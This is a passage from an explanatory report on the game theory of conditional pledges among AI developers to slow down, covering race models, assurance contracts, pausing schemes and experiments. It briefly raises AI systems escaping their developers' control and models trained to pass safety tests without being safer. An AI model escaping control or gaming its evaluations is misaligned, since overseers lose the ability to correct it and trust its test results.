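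This result is a bit fragile. If A is certain that B will refuse, A has no reason to file, so neither company might ever do so. Filing may also lower a company's payoff, for example if it has to admit inspectors before it knows whether its rival will file. If the loss is 0.2, A should file only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will too. The registrar also has to detect cheating, since a company that files and secretly keeps racing gets a payoff of 4.

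*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an equivalent example about a divorce. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. The flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards a spouse who comes without a lawyer and cooperates unconditionally. With these payoffs, a company that slows down unilaterally gives its rivals no reason to do the same.

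### Why two honest promises may change nothing

AI developers have no such registrar. Suppose that A and B each post "I slow if you slow" on their websites, and both mean it. They keep their word if both slow down, but also if both race, because then neither one's condition has been met. The two promises only rule out the outcomes in which one company slows and the other doesn't.

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the same offer the day after Anthropic made its own in June 2026, all three companies could have carried on training new models without breaking a promise.

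Some combinations of promises are impossible to keep. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

The companies therefore need a way to select the outcome in which both slow down. One company could go first. If A slows down, B's promise obliges B to follow, but A gets a payoff of only 1 until B does, so each would like the other to start. They could decide who starts by drawing lots, using a method Kalai and colleagues describe for awarding a prize that two people can't share. Each company puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, A starts, and otherwise B does. A company that picks its number at random has an even chance of going second, whatever the other writes.

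A simpler remedy is a two-party assurance contract, in which each company's promise depends on the other company's promise instead of its conduct. If both sign a document that says "I slow from 1 March if you have signed this same document by then" before that date, both are clearly committed to slowing.

### The stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, A wants to cheat even when it is sure that B will slow down. Suppose the companies come to believe that racing alone is dangerous because a hurried AI system might escape their control, so the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 while the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to slow down if B does, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to race if B races.

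Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a rabbit gets nothing.

Nobody has to enforce a pledge in a stag hunt, because neither company wants to race while the other slows. But each must be confident enough that the other will slow. If B races, A loses 1 by slowing, because it gets 1 instead of 2. If B slows, A gains 0.5 by slowing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. A should slow if it thinks the probability that B will slow is greater than the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

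A public pledge might provide some of that confidence, but it is weak evidence because a company that plans to race also gains from persuading its rival to slow down (a payoff of 2.5 instead of 2).

### What game theorists have proved

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" an exact meaning by having each player submit a computer program that reads the text of the other player's program before choosing a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the original idea to a 1988 article by Howard. A player could, for example, submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

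If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. With the payoffs above, the player who switched gets at most 2 instead of 3. Neither player gains by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, for any number of players, suitable programs can make an outcome stable if the players' strategies can produce it and it gives every player at least its security level. A player's security level is the payoff that the others can't stop it from getting. In the example, this is 2, because a company that races never gets less.

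The proof assumes that the programs can read each other, that they always finish running, and that somebody carries out the moves they choose. The programs must also match exactly. Under that rule, a company that promised a pause of "six months" would treat a rival's promise of "26 weeks" as a refusal. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements "very brittle". They study programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that programs that behave alike are treated alike. Oesterheld had earlier proposed a less brittle program for the same reason in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). Companies would similarly need to compare what their pledges require rather than how they are worded.

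Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger result for two players. They define a commitment device as anything, such as a lawyer or a contract, that sets a player's move based on the other player's device. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, some set of devices lets the players reach every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each at least its security level. These include payoffs that require a shared lottery, which Tennenholtz's result doesn't cover. Either player may also decline to commit and play the game without a device.

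This theorem has demanding assumptions too. It assumes that the commitments bind, that each device can observe the other, and that both players know the payoffs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. AI developers also know things about their own progress that their rivals don't. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for outcomes where no player has a reason to misreport that information.

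The theorems establish that conditional commitments can support a joint slowdown, but they don't guarantee one. Both companies racing is also a stable outcome, and so are unequal deals. For example, suppose both normally slow down, but a lottery lets A race alone one time in three. A then gets 3.33 on average and B gets 2.33. B might accept, since it would otherwise get 2, but it would prefer an equal deal. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine two parties choosing the same contract unless they talk first.

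### When no pledge helps

Now suppose A is well ahead and expects to win. Its payoff is 5 if both race and 3 if both slow, while B's payoffs stay the same. If both file with the registrar, B's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and A's falls from 5 to 3, so B would be happy to sign but A would refuse.

If A gets at least 5 by racing, whatever B does, it has no reason to accept a joint slowdown worth 3. Better verification doesn't change this, because A would rather race even if it trusted B to slow down. The theorems don't help either, because the slowdown gives A less than its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself.

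A might still sign a different deal if B offered something in return or if the slowdown preserved A's lead. Amodei makes the second kind of demand when he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. But if Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, China will reject the terms that satisfy the leader. A would sign the original pledge if a frightening test result convinced it that racing together was worth only 2.5.

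### What models of the AI race add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how careful to be. Care lowers the chance of disaster but slows the team down. Hostility between the teams makes disaster more likely, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress, because a team that finds a competitor close behind is tempted to take less care. This is a problem for conditional pledges, because the parties need to check each other and those checks can reveal progress. Ideally, an inspector would tell each team whether its rival is keeping its promise without revealing how close the rival is to winning.

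Abraham and colleagues object that this model leaves out why the players invest in AI. In their own model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country does it, both face added risk. Suppose that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The expected gain is a quarter of 8, or 2. If both countries think the expected harm from the added risk is less than 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if they think it is more than 2, joint caution is stable once they reach it, as in a stag hunt.

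*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the same idea in terms of the probability of catastrophe. If your rival has paused, you can pause too and get nothing, or build and risk catastrophe. When catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, you should pause if its probability is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% when catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% when it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%. A commenter replied that if advanced AI could stop people from dying of old age, a leader may personally gain a great deal from winning quickly, which would raise the threshold.

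Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and measure how bad the catastrophe is in units of how good a safe win is. Take two equally capable states that expect the winner to get everything and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Their formulas then give three ranges:

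- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 units, each state wants to race even if the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so only an enforced pledge would work.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 units, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. Trust is the obstacle, and a believable pledge could remove it.
- Above about 8.9 units, each state pauses even if the other races, so neither needs a pledge.

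The result changes when one state is far ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both make the same choice, and the catastrophe would mean a loss of between about 1 and 3.7 units, the leader pauses whatever its rival does and the laggard races to catch up. In the example with A and B, the leader refused. The cases differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that a leader who pauses alongside its rival will still probably reach superintelligence first, only more safely, whereas A loses much of its advantage by slowing down. Negotiators would therefore want to know whether a proposed slowdown would keep the leader ahead, since this affects who will object.

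The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The 15% is a rough figure from expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump rejected a slowdown. Root (2026) is more cautious about the same mechanism, writing in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding accumulating catastrophic risks to his series of race models could create conditions for cooperation.

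Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider companies instead of states and name five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the example:

- High trust: A thinks that B is likely to slow down.
- Shared upside: both slowing is worth a lot (the 3).
- Low exposure: slowing alone doesn't cost much (the 1 is not far below the 2).
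- Low advantage: racing alone doesn't gain much (the 4 is lower).
- Shared downside: both racing is bad for both (the 2 is lower).

Without enforcement, a pledge mostly affects how much rivals trust each other. Enforcement can also reduce A's exposure if B cheats, for example by releasing A from the pledge as soon as that happens, and reduce the advantage B gains by cheating, for example by fining B.

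### Do states face a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as that case assumes, rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overturn democracy at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

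On this view, the United States and China would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and each would race only because it expected the other to. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A pledge would reverse that decision if it convinced the United States that the chance of China building was below 10%.

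They mention a conditional commitment as one way out of a trust dilemma. But they doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely mainly on verification. They think verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because a joint pause is so much better than a race.

People who think the winner takes nearly everything disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay the blog post quotes, wrote that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so the temptation to break an agreement would be too great. Hunter Ash, whom the post also quotes, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can leave its nuclear weapons unused and retaliate if attacked, but may have no chance to retaliate if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and controls it. Goldstein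 and Salib oppose the race but partly agree, writing in Lawfare that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out.

The blog post answers that a worse outcome from losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, because how bad losing is doesn't affect what A should do when its rival has paused. But the worse losing is, the more confident A must be that its rival has paused. In the stag hunt above, A needed to be two-thirds confident. If slowing alone is worth −20 instead of 1, A needs to be about 98% confident, and few pledges will make it that confident.

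Katzke and Futerman would reply that racing together is also terrible. If racing together is worth −19.5, a state that slows alone gives up very little, and the confidence required falls to one half. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much worse it is to lose the race than to be in it. Their argument also works only if governments see the dangers as they do, and the US and Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposal in September 2026 give little sign that they do.

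### Repeated races, and races that end

In the examples so far, each company chooses only once. Real developers choose again with each new model, so they can punish a rival that cheats. Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, and each slows down until the other cheats, then races every year after that. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first year, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, by getting 2 instead of 3. If A cares about later years as much as this one, it can't expect to gain overall by cheating as long as the chance of the race continuing for another year is always at least one half.

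This arrangement fails if both companies know which year will be the last. Neither can be punished later for racing in that year, so both race. Because they will race in the last year whatever happens, the threat to do so doesn't deter either of them from racing the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both race from the start.

AGI might end the race at an unknown time, which avoids this unravelling but makes joint caution harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these returns matter most, and joint caution can last if the returns are higher when both countries are cautious than when both accelerate. That may not be true if customers mainly pay for the newest models. As AGI becomes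 more likely to arrive in the next round, the prize for being first matters more and there is less time to punish a cheat. If the chance that the race between A and B continues for another year falls from 90% to 30%, the expected number of later years falls from nine to about 0.4. A country that cheats then gains 1 and loses about 0.4, even if the prize hasn't grown.

The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when the developers are close to building the systems that worry them most. Starting earlier would help, but Amodei argues that researchers learn less by slowing down while models are weak. An enforced pledge like the registrar's avoids the problem because it works even if the companies play only once. In a stag hunt, the end of the race matters less, because a company that is sure its rival will slow down has no reason to cheat even in the final round.

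## What does a workable pledge have to specify?

Anthropic's June 2026 offer left most of its terms open. A pledge that rivals can accept has to specify whose restraint it requires, how much and for how long. These choices affect who will sign and how much good the pledge does.

### Which rivals count, and how many must join

A pledge can list the rivals by name or describe them. A list is easy to apply but goes out of date when a new company reaches the frontier. A description such as "any developer whose best model scores within ten points of the leader" covers newcomers, but the parties then have to agree on a test and who will run it.

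The participation threshold involves a similar trade-off. If every frontier developer must join, no signer can fall behind one that stayed out, but any developer can block the pledge by refusing. A lower threshold lets the pledge start without the reluctant developers, but they keep racing. Counting developers may also mislead, because five out of seven could join while the other two own most of the chips. The pledge could therefore also require signers to hold a minimum share of the industry's computing power, much as some climate treaties take effect only once their parties account for a set share of emissions.

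*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) shows how the threshold affects the decision to join, using the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. Someone who works alone loses 100 in wasted effort because the dike is too low. If everyone works, each person gains 900, but someone who stays home while the others work gains 950.

Under an assurance contract, the mayor starts work only if enough people sign up, so nobody wastes any effort. But people may still stay home in the hope that the others will manage without them. If the mayor requires everyone to sign up, nobody can hope for that, because one absentee stops the work.

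Even then, the town may flood if signing up takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, because anyone who expects a neighbour to stay home will stay home too. Similarly, a company that expects its rival to refuse won't file with the registrar.

### Paying developers to sign

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who signed if too few others did. He calls this a dominant assurance contract, because signing is then each person's best choice whatever the others do.

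Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives the example of a project that costs $800 and would be worth $100 to each of ten people. An organiser asks each person to pay $80 and promises to go ahead only if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, the people who signed pay nothing and receive $5 each.

If you expect the other nine to sign, you gain $20 by signing and nothing by refusing, because your refusal stops the project. If you expect somebody else to refuse, you get the $5 bonus by signing and nothing by refusing. Signing is better in both cases, so all ten sign and the organiser doesn't have to pay the bonus.

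A foundation or government could make AI developers the same kind of offer. The bonus only has to outweigh the cost of signing. It could be tiny compared with the cost of a pause, because a developer receives it only when nobody has to pause.

But the bonus doesn't help if the developers would rather race than pause together. Suppose each person in the example must still pay $80, but the project is worth only $70 to them. In Tabarrok's model, nine people then sign and one refuses, so the organiser pays out $45 and the project fails. AI developers that disliked a pledge could similarly sign it hoping another would refuse.

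Free riding also returns when the threshold is lower than the number of people. If eight signatures out of ten are enough, eight people sign and the other two benefit without contributing.

The organiser also has to know roughly how much the result is worth to everyone. Tabarrok models a case in which people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. In a large group, the most profitable contract then succeeds only about half the time. A forum post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, treats this uncertainty as the main reason such contracts can't raise much money under realistic conditions. Tabarrok is more optimistic, and writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he helped run.

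### A walkout by researchers

A proposal from May 2026 would have researchers, rather than companies, sign an assurance contract. Each signer would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months once N researchers at each frontier developer had made the same promise. The proposal doesn't set K or N, and its first step would be a survey of what researchers might be willing to do. Signers could take leave, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each developer, without naming the developers.

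The provisional list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the walkout requires N signers at each one, no developer could continue with a full staff while the others lose researchers. But if DeepSeek's researchers can't sign safely, the threshold won't be met and the walkout won't happen at any of the developers.

Signers could lose their jobs. Many researchers in the United States are foreigners, and those on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The website would also have to confirm that signers work where they claim to, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to do this.

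One respondent suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would do little to slow it. The respondent also wanted signers to promise explicitly to work on safety in the meantime. The developers this respondent considered untrustworthy, such as Meta and xAI, were by the respondent's estimate only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long walkout would need to include people from xAI. The proposer answered that the companies still need their researchers, but agreed that this might not last.

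A donor could add a refund bonus, paying the signers if too few researchers had joined by a deadline. However, the people in Tabarrok's example have to hand over their $80 once everyone signs, while nobody can make a researcher walk out. Some would sign for the bonus and keep working even if enough others joined. A fund to replace lost wages during the walkout would probably help more, since signers give up the most after the threshold is met.

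### What the signers promise, and how much

Signers could stop training large models, stop using their newest models for their own research, delay releases, or spend more on safety.

A halt to large training runs leaves researchers free to improve their methods on small models. Alaga and Schuett warn that these improvements could combine into a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends. A limit on internal use, like Anthropic's 14-day rule, reduces how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't easily see whether a company follows it. A pledge to delay a model's release is easy for anyone to check, but the delay costs the company revenue and doesn't stop it from building the next model.

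A promise to spend money on safety is the easiest to make and perhaps also to fake, because companies can relabel other work as safety. Even spending on real safety work may speed up the race, since some safety methods also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

The signers must also agree on an amount. Suppose A would accept a pause of up to six months, B up to three months and C only one month. They could write the pledge in several ways:

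- An all-or-nothing pledge requires all three to pause for three months. C refuses, so nobody pauses.
- Under a matching pledge, everyone pauses for as long as the least ambitious signer. All three pause for one month. A risks nothing by offering six months, because it never has to pause for longer than the others.
- Under a stepwise pledge, all three pause for two weeks and check on each other, then continue for another two weeks if nobody has cheated.

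The weakness of matching is that C decides how long everyone pauses. A and B could pause for three months without C, but C would then gain three months on both of them.

If the pause is divided into steps, a signer whose rival cheats loses only about two weeks, plus the time it takes to notice. C might also agree to a second month after seeing the others keep their word for the first. But it is hard to plan serious safety research around a pause that could end in two weeks. And if everyone knows which step is the last, that step is as vulnerable to cheating as the known last year of a race.

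### What starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, which they proposed in 2023, uses failed safety tests as the trigger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and stops publishing related research.
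3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. The other developers also strengthen their safeguards where necessary.
5. The developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

The scheme doesn't define when a model has failed or which other models are similar to it. Developers would probably argue about both. If the tests are too sensitive, companies will keep stopping work for no good reason, and if they aren't sensitive enough, a dangerous model will pass.

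Companies could also manipulate the trigger. A developer might train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. A developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, while a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret and protecting whistleblowers.

The end of the pause raises similar problems. A fixed date lets companies and investors plan, but it might arrive before anyone understands what went wrong. If the pause lasts until the developers reach a safety threshold, they might never reach it. Developers whose own models have not failed will probably want to resume first, so it matters who decides. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which mainly differ in this respect:

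| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, using penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
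| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. They doubt that developers would sign the contract that the second version requires. They think a mutual auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. Eventually, they think, the law should require pausing. The versions also carry different risks under competition law.

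A mutual auditor would have a lot of power, since a pause could cost a company billions of dollars. A developer might accept such an auditor only if the tests were fairly objective, its main competitors had also joined and it trusted the auditor. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have some of the access a mutual auditor would need, but their job does not include making one company pause because another's model has failed.

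### What happens after one breach

The simplest rule is that one breach releases everyone. This gives each signer a strong reason to comply, because a signer that cheats quickly loses the benefit of the others' restraint. But a false accusation or an honest mistake could then end the pledge. A signer that regretted joining could also commit a small breach to get out.

A more proportionate rule would let the others catch up. If B secretly trains a model for three weeks, A and C may each train for three weeks, and then all three return to the pause. Nobody gains a lead, but the pause becomes three weeks shorter. The signers would also have to agree on how long B's breach lasted.

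A contract could make B pay a penalty instead. But courts often can't force a company to keep a promise, only to pay for breaking it, so B might choose to pay and continue. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest penalties that rise with revenue. They also suggest pressing cloud companies to cut off computing power to developers that break a pause, though this would have little effect on a developer that owns its data centres.

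### When some developers stay out

Suppose the signers pause for six months, while the most advanced non-signer is four months behind and continues at its usual speed. The non-signer catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the signers resume.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures AI progress by combining many benchmarks into one index. It found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

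This estimate is generous to the followers because it treats an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was eight points on the index, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI puts the frontier's rise at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

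Others disagree about the size of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated it at 4.4 months in September. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

By November the lag may have grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It reports that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the leaders' models. With a seven-month lag, a six-month pause would leave the signers one month ahead.

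But the outsider might be American. If a developer two months behind the leader refused to sign, it would be four months ahead after the same pause.

All these figures depend on the outsiders keeping their speed when the leaders stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Followers save money by copying the leaders' ideas and by training on the answers of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. The essay estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can let a developer get the same results with several times less computing power. This matters to developers with small budgets, such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

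A pause would stop the supply of new models to learn from, but followers could still learn from the models the leaders had already released. According to the essay, copying mostly helps developers catch up, not overtake. An outsider might therefore keep its full speed for the first four months and slow down only once it had drawn level. If it then continued at half speed, after six months it would be one month ahead instead of two.

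The signers could slow the outsiders earlier by restricting access to their best models during the pause, though they would also lose customers. But outsiders might speed up if they hired researchers frustrated by the pause.

### Ending the pause when the gap narrows

The signers could protect themselves with a clause that ends the pause once the best outsider is within, say, two months of the leader. The table shows how this clause would affect a six-month pause.

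| Outsider's lag and speed | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, usual speed | Outsider ends 2 months ahead | Pause lasts 2 months; leader keeps a 2-month lead |
| 4 months, half speed | Leader ends 1 month ahead | Pause lasts 4 months; leader keeps a 2-month lead |
| 7 months, usual speed | Leader ends 1 month ahead | Pause lasts 5 months; leader keeps a 2-month lead |
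| 9 months, usual speed | Leader ends 3 months ahead | Pause lasts the full 6 months; leader keeps a 3-month lead |

The clause makes the pledge safer for the leader, who is then more likely to sign. It also makes staying out less attractive. In the first row, the outsider gains only two months on the signers instead of six.

The clause is less useful to a signer in second place. Suppose B is three months behind the leader and the outsider is four. By the time the outsider is within two months of the leader, it is a month ahead of B. B would prefer to measure the gap from its own position, but the outsider is already only one month behind B, so the pause would never start.

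China would have little reason to welcome the clause, since it guarantees that the pause ends before a Chinese developer catches up. That would keep China in permanent second place, which Salib expects it to reject. Chinese developers might still accept the clause if they could join the pause and receive something in return, such as access to chips.

The parties would also need to agree on how to measure the gap. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims could be true, because general benchmarks don't measure dangerous cyber capabilities. A clause based on cyber capabilities might therefore have let the pause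 continue when one based on general benchmarks would have ended it.

Any measure based on released models also rewards secrecy. An outsider that wanted the signers to stay paused could keep its best model private until it was well ahead. And a signer that wanted to resume could exaggerate an outsider's progress.

Choosing the number of months might be even harder. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If the signers insisted on a lead of eight months when the outsiders were only seven months behind, the clause would prevent the pause from starting.

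## Do people and simulated developers cooperate when promises are conditional?

Many people will make a sacrifice for a group if others do too, even when they would earn more by refusing. Economists measure this with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The usual version is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

### How many people cooperate conditionally?

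Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A student who put in a token therefore lost 0.6, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

Each student filled in a table, in effect a list of conditional pledges, stating how many tokens they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. The answers had real consequences because a die picked one student in each group whose table set their contribution, based on what the other three had chosen to give unconditionally. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

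Half of the students (22) offered more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, offered nothing no matter what the others gave. Six offered more as the others gave more, up to about 10 tokens, and then offered less. Three fitted none of these patterns.

Only four students matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators offered somewhat less than the others gave, which can destroy cooperation over time. If everyone in a group gives 10 tokens in the first round and 80% of the previous average in each later round, they give 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1 in the eleventh. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this shortfall is why contributions fall in almost all repeated public goods experiments. If AI companies promise safety measures "comparable" to their rivals' and each interprets the word slightly in its own favour, those measures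 could weaken in the same way.

This was a small experiment, but others have found a similar mix of people. According to *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), conditional cooperation is the most common pattern when people decide simultaneously, free riding is frequent, and unconditional cooperation is very rare. In an experiment described in the same paper, people decided one after another, and 66.9% were conditional cooperators when they knew their place in the queue. This is mildly encouraging for a company considering slowing down first.

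### Binding offers

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested what happens when people can make binding conditional offers. His 195 participants in Heidelberg played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and either kept them all or put them all into a project. Each contribution paid 6 points to each of the five members.

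In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player either refused or stated how many other contributors they required, from none to all four. A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions were all met and made them contribute. If all five required four others, all five contributed. If three players each required two others, a fourth required four and the fifth refused, only the first three contributed.

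The computer does the job of the registrar in the example with companies A and B. It also prevents a case where everyone makes an honest conditional promise and nobody acts on it, because it always picks the result with the most contributors.

Reischmann ran two versions of the game. In one, everybody benefited from the project and knew that the others did too. In the other, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from it, and players knew only whether they themselves benefited. The table shows how often the players who benefited from the project contributed in the last ten rounds.

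| | Simple choice | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits and knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Some players may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

The players who gained nothing almost always refused, much as a developer that would rather win might refuse a pause. The others still cooperated with each other.

When everyone benefited, groups using conditional offers and groups using simple choice contributed at similar rates in the early rounds, but contributions then rose under conditional offers and fell under simple choice. When some players might not benefit, cooperation under conditional offers dropped sharply at the very end, partly because some players tried to free ride on arrangements that collapsed without them.

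Conditional offers don't always get everybody to join. If four players each offer to join only if three others do, and the fifth refuses, the four receive 24 points each and the fifth receives 34. None of the four gains by withdrawing, because the project would then fail and everyone would get 10. A participation threshold below 100% allows the same free riding.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, give a theoretical reason for the high contributions. They assume that players never switch to an offer that makes them worse off immediately, or to one that could later leave them contributing in a worse outcome than the current one. They prove that groups of such players settle only on outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the experiment, the groups that settled did reach such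 outcomes. But by Reischmann's count, only about half of the offers were this cautious, so the theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than it described the offers that led to them.

Contributions in this experiment were all or nothing. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the method to offers of the form "x units if y units are contributed in total". For example, a company could promise to delay for three months if all the developers' delays, including its own, add up to at least 15 months.

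### One common number

Players can also negotiate one rule for everyone instead of making separate offers. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this idea, which comes from proposals for a uniform carbon price, in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Groups of four people in unequal positions negotiated a binding contract over a computer network. The instructions never mentioned climate change, according to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*.

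Groups that negotiated one minimum contribution for everybody cooperated substantially more than groups whose members made individual commitments or groups that negotiated a complex joint commitment. One plausible reason is that a player who argues for a higher common minimum raises everyone's contribution, while a player who improves a separate offer contributes more and may get nothing back.

AI developers might reach agreement more easily by negotiating one number, such as a waiting period in days, than by comparing one company's delayed release with another's safety budget. The same number would still hurt some developers more than others, since a six-week wait is worse for a company with a rival close behind.

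In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) found that a binding unanimous vote produced higher contributions than separate voluntary decisions, even though any player could block an agreement. The players did not know how much the group had to raise. They probably had much less reason to use their veto than a leading AI company would have to refuse a common rule.

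### Promises that nobody enforces

In these experiments, the computer enforces the contracts. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, studied a game without enforcement. Players chose a target for the group, announced their own pledges and then decided what to contribute. Some groups also had a review modelled on the one in the Paris climate agreement, which is meant to show whether the parties make comparable pledges and keep them.

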